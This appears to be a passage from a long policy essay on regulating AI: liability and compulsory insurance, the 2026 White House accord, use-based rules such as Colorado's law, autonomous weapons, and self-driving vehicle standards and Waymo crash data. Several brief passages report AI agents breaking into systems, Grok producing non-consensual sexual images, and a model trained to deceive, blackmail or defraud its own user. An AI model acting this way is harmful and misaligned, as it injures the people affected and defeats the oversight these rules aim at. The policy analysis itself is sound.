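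Weil wants *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities.

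Lawsuits after the fact don't help if the harm is too large for anyone to pay or insure, and Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. He therefore wants courts to charge for the risk of catastrophe in advance by adding punitive damages (sums beyond the victim's loss) in cases over smaller accidents.

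Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller, related accident. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $10 million, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

A developer could respond to punitive damages by preventing only the small accidents. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and answers that the extra damages should depend heavily on how closely the small accident is tied to the catastrophe, so that preventing one tends to prevent the other. This makes sense in principle, but a court would have to estimate both that connection and the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Shavell (2011) argues in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*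 that liability has an advantage over taxes because the state can make injurers pay for the harm that occurs, without having to estimate expected harm. Weil's punitive damages give up much of that advantage.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. And if a catastrophe happens without a smaller accident first, the developer never has to pay punitive damages.

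Compulsory insurance is more practical. If the developer with $2 billion to lose had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, would be $100 million at a 1% risk and $50 million at 0.5%. If the insurer can check the monitoring and lowers the premium for it, the developer spends $20 million on monitoring and saves $50 million on the premium. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same with or without monitoring, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer now bears the first $2 billion too.

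The US nuclear industry has had a scheme like this for almost seventy years. In the 1950s, insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible reactor accident, and power companies didn't want to build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large nuclear power site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that total, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

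Because operators pay for each other's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body. A shared pool might give AI developers a similar reason to watch one another. But Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million, so no accident has drawn on the shared layer. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, more than ten times the whole American pool. For an accident that large, the cap has the same effect as the $2 billion limit in the example.

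Price-Anderson also never replaced regulation. A federal agency licenses and inspects every reactor, so the scheme combines liability and regulation, as Shavell recommends, and doesn't show that insurance could be enough on its own. Insurers of frontier AI would have few past accidents to base prices on, though nuclear insurers had the same difficulty in 1957.

### Objections to regulation

The $80 million mistake illustrates the simplest objection to advance rules, which is that officials don't know enough to write them. One reply is that officials can require results or outside checks and leave the methods to the company. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. But a company can more easily satisfy a vague duty with a weak test.

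Car safety provides some evidence that officials can write useful rules despite knowing less than the engineers. In 2015 the US vehicle regulator estimated that safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Carmakers introduced some of these technologies before any rule required them, so not all of those lives were saved by regulation. Seat belts also changed slowly enough for officials to study them over decades, which they can't do with AI models.

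Another objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. In August 2026, the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss regulating frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller labs' discontent.

Rules can favour big companies even when no company has captured the regulator, because big companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) measured the effects of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

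Lawmakers can respond by exempting small companies. Mehta borrows a method from banking that would put the heaviest duties on the largest labs and spare small and open-source projects most of them. This conflicts with Shavell's analysis, in which small companies have the least to lose and so the least reason to be careful. The exemption makes sense only if small companies can't build anything very dangerous.

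Rules can also prevent useful products from appearing. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the privacy law drove out about a third of them and cut the arrival of new ones by half. They didn't measure what people gained in privacy, so the study doesn't show whether the law did more harm than good. The harm from losing or delaying products should count as part of the cost of care. If the $20 million of monitoring also delayed a medicine and the delay did $40 million of harm, the total cost would be $60 million, more than the $50 million benefit. Liability has the same problem, since fear of lawsuits can also keep a product off the market.

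The Trump administration puts most weight on foreign rivals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presents American dominance in AI as a matter of economic and national security. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

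A country can apply its rules to everything sold there, including foreign products, so regulation needn't put local companies at a disadvantage in their own market. But those rules don't restrain a rival's army or hackers, and that is where the objection that regulation helps foreign rivals is strongest. How much a rule helps them depends on how long it delays domestic developers, and a month of testing delays them far less than a ban. Nobody seems to have measured how far safety rules have set one country's AI developers behind another's. Large damages or compulsory insurance would slow American developers too, so the objection isn't specific to regulation.

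### The White House Accord

Company promises avoid some of these problems. Companies know their own systems and can revise a promise much faster than a legislature can revise a law. The most prominent test so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

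Public concern was high after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and congressional elections were five weeks away. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the accord as an attempt to respond to that concern without new government rules. The accord was still a change for an administration whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside safety assessments as "pseudoscience".

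The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
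2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force. It includes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review points out. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". He added that the companies would be at stake if something went wrong.

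Trump's point about the companies' own interests has some merit. The developer with $2 billion to lose needs just over $10 million in extra incentive to buy the monitoring. A public promise could provide that incentive if breaking the promise would cost the company that much in lost customers, departing staff or political goodwill. But this works only if outsiders learn that the promise was broken, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish an audit.

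It also does not define an independent auditor. Each company chooses and pays its own, and Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit misses major risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the loophole is real, because two signatories could both keep their promises with audits of very different quality.

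On 15 October the administration's AI task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

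As of 5 December 2026, none of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them. Having dates does make the promise easier to check. A reporter could find out whether Meta has hired an auditor, but would have more trouble learning whether the auditor saw anything important. Eastland reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, so their use of evaluators would be weak evidence of the accord's influence.

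The text also leaves room for a law ("it may make sense to codify these steps"), and some members of Congress want to make independent evaluation compulsory. The signatories would find it awkward to object to the principle, because they have called the controls and audits critical to a safe future and promised to carry them out whether or not the law requires it. A law with the same four layers would add a penalty for breaking that promise, and could also cover companies that never made it.

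## Regulating what AI is used for

The White House accord places all its controls inside the companies that build frontier models. Many investors and researchers would rather regulate how people use models and leave model-building mostly alone. They argue that the harm a model can do depends on the setting it is used in, that the same model can be used for good and bad purposes, and that existing law already forbids most of the bad uses. They also argue that rules on building models burden research and may restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

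### An email with nothing wrong in it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the safety of an AI model depends on the setting in which it is used in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and the recipient should open a document. The malicious content is all in the document, which the model is never given. A developer who wanted to stop a model from ever writing a phishing email would therefore have to stop it from writing emails at all.

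They say much the same about biological weapons. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions to a model would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help one would also have to refuse bioengineers. They would put the main defences at the point of attack. For example, email scanners and lists of known bad links stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

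Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than their title suggests. They accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are wrong in any setting, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to deliberate misuse. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find, which would place a duty on suppliers. Given these exceptions, their position isn't very far from that of the reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

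The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 make it hard to maintain the argument's 2024 claim that openly released models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. The phishing example also assumes a model that writes one email and has no other information about the crime. An agent that picks the victim, writes the email, builds the trap and logs in with the stolen password would have information about every step, so a developer could at least try to train it to refuse. A careful criminal might still divide the job among several agents, giving each only a part that looks innocent.

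### Hammers, internet protocols and existing law

The best-known statement of the legal argument for regulating use is Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI start-ups, whose costs would rise under rules on building models.

Perault writes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no separate regime for making hammers. US lawmakers likewise regulated the browsers and websites that people use, not the internet's basic protocols. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. A rule about the mathematics of model training wouldn't change whether a fraudster is guilty, so Perault would rather spend the effort on training prosecutors. Start-ups also can't put dozens of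 lawyers on a complicated rule, as a large company can.

Comparing AI to a hammer is a selective argument for regulating uses rather than the technology. Governments regulate how companies make aircraft and medicines, and unlike a hammer, an AI agent can choose its own target. The internet is also a mixed precedent, since for years nobody had to secure the video recorders used in the attack that took Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, offline.

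Perault's argument about existing law is stronger, as Grok shows. Grok, xAI's model, is built into the social network X, where it generated sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* describes how regulators in Britain, Australia, Brazil, India and elsewhere used existing laws to put pressure on X, while French prosecutors opened an investigation. The authorities could move quickly because they did not need persuading that such images were harmful.

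But the Just Security article argues that regulators should govern what the model can do, which Perault would oppose. Deleting the images and punishing users one at a time leaves the image generator running. X blocked some requests in some countries, but that did little for a woman in Britain if somebody abroad could still make the picture and send it there within minutes. Existing law was enough to start an investigation, but the obvious remedy was a change to the product.

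The argument about free speech does not clearly favour rules on uses either, because these rules can also face constitutional challenges. In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law regulating the use of AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

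In July xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns non-intimate pictures of people into realistic intimate images, on free speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September a federal court declined to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. A ruling on those grounds doesn't settle how far the Constitution protects a model or its images. However the courts rule on images, the speech argument looks weaker for a model that sends commands to a brake.

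### Rules on uses and rules on conduct

"Regulating use" can mean two different things, which Dean Ball distinguished in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A government can write special rules for AI in classrooms, police departments, household appliances and so on. Or it can regulate conduct by applying existing laws, such as those against fraud and theft, whatever tool the offender used, and amending the law only where AI makes a new crime possible. Ball, who later proposed entity-based regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan, prefers regulating conduct to writing special rules. Most of what Perault proposes also regulates conduct, although his title suggests otherwise.

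Ball's example is a demonstration in which an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at himself and asked the company's new model, GPT-4o, to guess his emotional state. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. A person may lawfully make the same guess from a colleague's face, so Ball sees no reason to forbid software to do it. One could answer that software can watch every employee all day and keep a record, which a colleague can't. This difference in scale may well justify a special rule, though Ball is right that the rule would then have to apply to a phone that has many other uses.

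Conduct law doesn't need a list of uses. It does, however, act mostly after the harm, so it shares the weaknesses of lawsuits.

Special rules for dangerous uses can act earlier. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), would focus them on areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Lawmakers can sort uses into tiers, with a few banned uses at the top and uses that need no special rules at the bottom. If a model at a waterworks only summarises the maintenance log, it may need no special rule. If it recommends a chlorine dose, the law could require an engineer to approve the figure. If it sets the dose itself, the law could require a mechanical limit on the pump that no software can override. The model might be identical in all three cases, and the limit on the pump would work even if nobody understood the model.

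### Uses that nobody listed

A tiered law works only for uses that someone anticipated. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that nobody could count the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, which might be used in anything from health care to space exploration. He compared regulating each use to whac-a-mole, at least for the most extreme risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators are mostly generalists with little time for AI, and that a rule about the right way to use a technology can outlaw better ways that nobody has tried.

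The same uncertainty counts against testing models before release. Fortune (2026) published an argument that no regulator could certify a system for every tool and context, since some of the tools won't exist yet. The article proposes evaluating systems continuously in real use, much as society supervises drivers and doctors.

Besides listing regulated uses, lawmakers could add a general clause, such as one that covers any use likely to cause death. The clause would cover unforeseen uses, but companies would have to guess what it means. A list is probably easier to write for physical systems, because comparatively few kinds of machine can kill people and most of them already have a regulator. A list helps less when an AI agent strays into a utility's network, because nobody chose that use.

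Another problem is that the user may be unable to see the fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive would arise while the developer trains the model, and that a deployer has little chance of detecting it. If a model might blackmail or defraud its own user, it makes no sense to place the duty on that user.

Ordinary faults raise the same difficulty. Suppose training leaves a warehouse robot's model with a flaw that makes it ignore one stop command in a million. Five hundred warehouses buy the robot, and a use-based rule requires each to test 10,000 stop commands. Each warehouse has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Together, they would test five million commands and see about five failures, with a 99% chance of at least one. But each failure would probably happen in a different warehouse, where the staff might mistake it for a local fault such as a loose cable.

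The developer could run the five million commands itself and would almost certainly recognise the pattern. A use-based law could achieve some of this by making deployers report failures to the developer, but five hundred companies would still be repeating one another's work.

### A job advertisement in Texas

The main economic objection to regulating uses is also that it multiplies duties in this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate it with HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. Its basic framework appeared in at least a dozen other states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk-management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments". These duties would have applied to any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking and insurance, or to opportunities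 such as jobs.

The problem was the word "decision", which covered small choices on the way to the final one. When a company advertises a job on social media, the network's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it can't apply. The company would therefore plausibly have needed an impact assessment before posting. It might also have needed one for using a language model to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a sensible judge might have rejected these readings, but a company's lawyers couldn't have counted on that.

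In their example, a small business places the advertisement, but by their own account the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The direct burden would have fallen on medium-sized and large employers.

They also worry that if every new use needs a formal assessment, senior managers at those companies will take over the decision and employees will try fewer things. Citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they argue that most of the economic benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from many people trying it in many ways. Formal assessments seem likely to discourage a clerk who wants help with a letter, but it may be sensible for somebody who wants to connect a model to a forklift truck to ask a senior manager first.

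### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado had already passed a law of this type, the 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205). It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. The act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take care to avoid such discrimination, including through risk management and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

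Two years of delays and failed amendments followed. Polis convened a task force that spent about six months on a replacement, according to the Colorado House Democrats. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US government moved to join the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

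Lawmakers then introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to the governor's doubts about a "complex compliance regime", pressure from industry and the lawsuit. The lawsuit can't be the only cause, because the task force was working well before xAI filed it. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been a little ahead of his time.

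The new law still depends on use. It covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. But it replaces most of the old preventive duties with information and a chance to object:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people about automated decisions and let them respond |
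| Before a decision | Risk management and impact assessments | A notice that software will play a part |
| After a refusal | Part of a broader set of consumer protections | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Small businesses | Some exemptions | No general exemption |

A Colorado employer could now post the Texas job advertisement without much worry. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes advertising and marketing from the decisions it covers, and it also excludes tools used only to draft text for human review of administrative work. Better drafting can therefore remove the absurd cases, but reducing the number of businesses under the law is harder. The National Law Review notes that the replacement law dropped the small-business exemption and allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation, though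 its duties are lighter.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, 1 January 2027, but differ in scope. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they exempt businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and personal data, and apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. The two states regulate the same use but define using AI differently, so an employer whose manager properly reviews every computer-generated ranking of applicants can fall outside California's rules and inside Colorado's.

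Colorado's 2024 act never came into operation, so it can't show whether use-based rules reduce discrimination. Enforcement of its replacement may also be delayed. The court handling xAI's suit ordered the state not to enforce either law for violations that occur up to two weeks after it rules on a request to block them, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October. Colorado's experience does show that a broad list of regulated uses can unite many opponents, since it affects banks, hospitals, employers and developers.

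The law also barely applies to machines. It largely exempts federally regulated medical devices, and nothing on its list involves driving a vehicle or moving a robot's arm.

### The military exemption

The kind of software that detects pedestrians so that a taxi can brake can also detect people for a drone to hit. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. This exempts weapons, although one would expect them to face the strictest rules if the danger depends on the use. A company that sells the same navigation software to an army and to farmers must still comply with the Act when it sells to farmers.

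The act's preamble gives two reasons for exempting military AI: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Governments also have practical reasons to keep weapons outside a civilian regulator's control, since publishing a weapon's test results would help the enemy. These reasons don't make bystanders any safer. A drone killing a villager by mistake is a clear case of the harm to outsiders that Schneier describes, and lawsuits are little help because US law bars claims against the government over combat by its forces in wartime.

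The United States governs autonomous weapons through an internal policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this standard doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

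A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. This resembles aircraft licensing, except that the department approves its own weapons. The department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and the directive exempts some human-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attack. A later administration can rewrite the directive without approval from Congress.

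Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to limit the rest. Several military powers have responded that the existing law of war is enough. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but its resolutions aren't binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

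The expert group's mandate ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group was to draft elements of a possible instrument, which governments would still have to negotiate and ratify before it bound them. For now, armies that use autonomous weapons are subject to the general law of war and their own governments' rules.

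## Self-driving vehicles as a test of use-based rules

It is easier to see how use-based rules work on roads than on battlefields, because governments regulated driving long before software could drive. In the United States, federal law covers the vehicle, while state law covers whoever drives it, through licences, traffic rules and insurance. Neither was designed for a driverless taxi, in which the vehicle is also the driver.

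Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. The manufacturer certifies that a car meets every standard and can sell it without the agency's prior approval, but the agency can test the car later and dispute the certification. The manufacturer must also recall a car with a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update.

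None of these standards tests how well software drives. InsideEVs notes that Waymo's taxis are mostly modified Jaguars. They have standard steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo never needed federal approval for the AI that drives them. It did need permits from California. States can act quickly when something goes wrong. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks.

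### A pedal for nobody's foot

Standards written for human drivers produce odd results when a vehicle has no driver. One rule requires the tyre-information label to be on the "driver's side", which some robotaxis don't have, according to the National Law Review. Others require wipers so that the driver can see the road, and a display so that the driver can see which gear the vehicle is in.

The brake standard is a more serious case. NHTSA's June 2026 proposal would no longer require a foot pedal in vehicles that no human can drive, but it would keep the stopping-distance test. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), the braking command would have to come from a system on board. A pedal within reach could also be a hazard, because a passenger might step on it by accident.

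The proposal makes sense for brakes, but the test would start only when the software sends the command to brake, so it wouldn't test how well the software drives. The standard allows a car about 70 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the software detects a pedestrian one second late at that speed, the car needs 28 more metres to stop, but its test result stays the same. The old standard didn't test the driver either, but the states' driving tests partly did.

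Manual controls also have a use that regulators may not have had in mind when they wrote the standard. DeMattia argues in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis* that a steering wheel would let somebody move a robotaxi that is blocking a fire engine. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, replies in effect that fire crews don't bring spare people to drive robotaxis away. Morrison is probably right that the car should move itself out of the way, but until it reliably does, a wheel has some value.

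As of 3 December 2026, NHTSA hadn't issued the final rules. Morrison said at a recent workshop that they would come soon, according to 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agency has proposed changes to six standards so far, and the existing versions stay in force until the changes are final.

### Zoox asks permission

In the meantime, a company that wants to leave out the pedals can apply for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with no manual controls and certified that it met every federal standard. In a letter defending that position, Zoox acknowledged that NHTSA thought some standards required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. In August 2025 the agency allowed Zoox to run the vehicles as a demonstration, provided it removed or covered its statements of compliance.

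On 30 July 2026, NHTSA went further and let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. NHTSA (2026) exempted them from parts of eight standards, on the ground that they were at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle. Zoox can't sell them to the public. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main operating conditions:

- Trained remote staff must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
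- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report each month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.
- After a crash, Zoox must send data, video and police reports by set deadlines.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission, and can order every vehicle to stop if it sees an imminent danger.

The remote staff must also be in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026). Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, but it still needed permits from two California agencies to do so in San Francisco.

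These conditions amount to a licence. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it got the exemption. Waymo has a fleet of roughly 4,000 but no comparable federal licence, because its cars have pedals and mirrors, though that equipment doesn't show how well the cars drive. NHTSA seems to be using an equipment exemption to supervise software because it has no driving standard. Baker Donelson reports that the agency wants Zoox's data partly to help it write such a standard.

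Tesla instead certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry in September 2026, the same week that Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, and no outcome had emerged by early December. It expanded to Dallas in November and plans to open in Miami on 10 December. Tesla is therefore growing without conditions such as the monthly reports required of the company that requested an exemption, at least until NHTSA decides whether Tesla's certificate was valid.

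### A driving test for software

There is still no standard for how automated vehicles must drive. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project with an arm of SAE, the engineers' association, to gather data for the first such standards. Morrison wants them finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a three-year project that began in July 2026 would run about six months past that.

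US law requires a vehicle standard to be objective, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. An objective test is easy to write for brakes but hard to write for driving software. If NHTSA publishes a test with a fixed junction and pedestrian, developers can train their software to handle that junction. If it varies the test too much, the same car might pass once and fail the next time. The agency has been testing junction scenarios with several companies on a closed site, using vehicles and dummy pedestrians that it can rearrange, which may be a reasonable compromise.

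Companies will have a lot of influence over the result. The law firm Hunton describes the project as the industry's chance to define the standards before NHTSA imposes them. The agency had also proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would judge the vehicles' safety, but withdrew it in June because it expected few companies to join.

### Approval first in Britain and at the UN

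Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may legally drive itself only after the government has authorised it as able to do so safely and lawfully without a human watching. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle behaves, and a taxi service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime.

The UK act aims for self-driving vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver because the average includes people who drive drunk. The full scheme is not due until the second half of 2027, but the government can already issue permits for pilot services. Autonomous Vehicle International reported the UK's first autonomous rides, by Uber and the British company Wayve, in September 2026. Waymo had opened to the public in Phoenix six years earlier.

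The UN forum in which most of Europe, Japan and many other countries agree common vehicle rules has moved in the same direction. Its first rules on automated driving, from 2021, covered only keeping to a lane. In January 2026 a working party approved a draft for automated driving in general and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system that auditors can check and write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Track tests, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in use are meant to show whether the argument is correct. The draft has one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries, like the United States, that let manufacturers certify their own.

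Safety cases have some support in Congress too. A House bill on driverless trucks would require manufacturers to document that their vehicles are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

American cities have meanwhile let large numbers of self-driving cars onto their roads and counted the crashes afterwards. Almost all the useful evidence concerns Waymo, because no other operator publishes its driverless mileage.

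The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Waymo publishes and regularly updates its own comparison. The insurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

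| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million in four cities, 2021–2024 | All drivers in the same areas and years, over 222 billion miles | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police |
| Waymo | 271.3 million in five areas, to June 2026 | All drivers of passenger vehicles on local surface streets, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives | 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
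| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million in four cities | All drivers, and separately drivers of the newest cars | 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars |

The IIHS researchers had to clean the data extensively before comparing crash rates. In the years they studied, companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while human drivers often did not report minor damage. A 2025 change brought the damage thresholds for reporting closer together. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with the automation switched off, then read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).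 At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is a judgement call. But people fail to report about half of all crashes, so the figure for human drivers is too low, and in that respect the comparison is probably unfair to self-driving vehicles.

The two largest studies disagree about San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 35% reduction there, the smallest in the three main cities, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in the three. Waymo counts injury crashes rather than all reportable crashes, covers later years, and weights its human benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive most. Each choice is defensible, but they change the result a great deal. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than for humans,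 but there were too few crashes to draw a firm conclusion.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average old car mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The Swiss Re comparison answers this well, because the gap hardly shrinks against the newest cars. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, which counts against the suspicion that robotaxis brake so strangely that people run into them.

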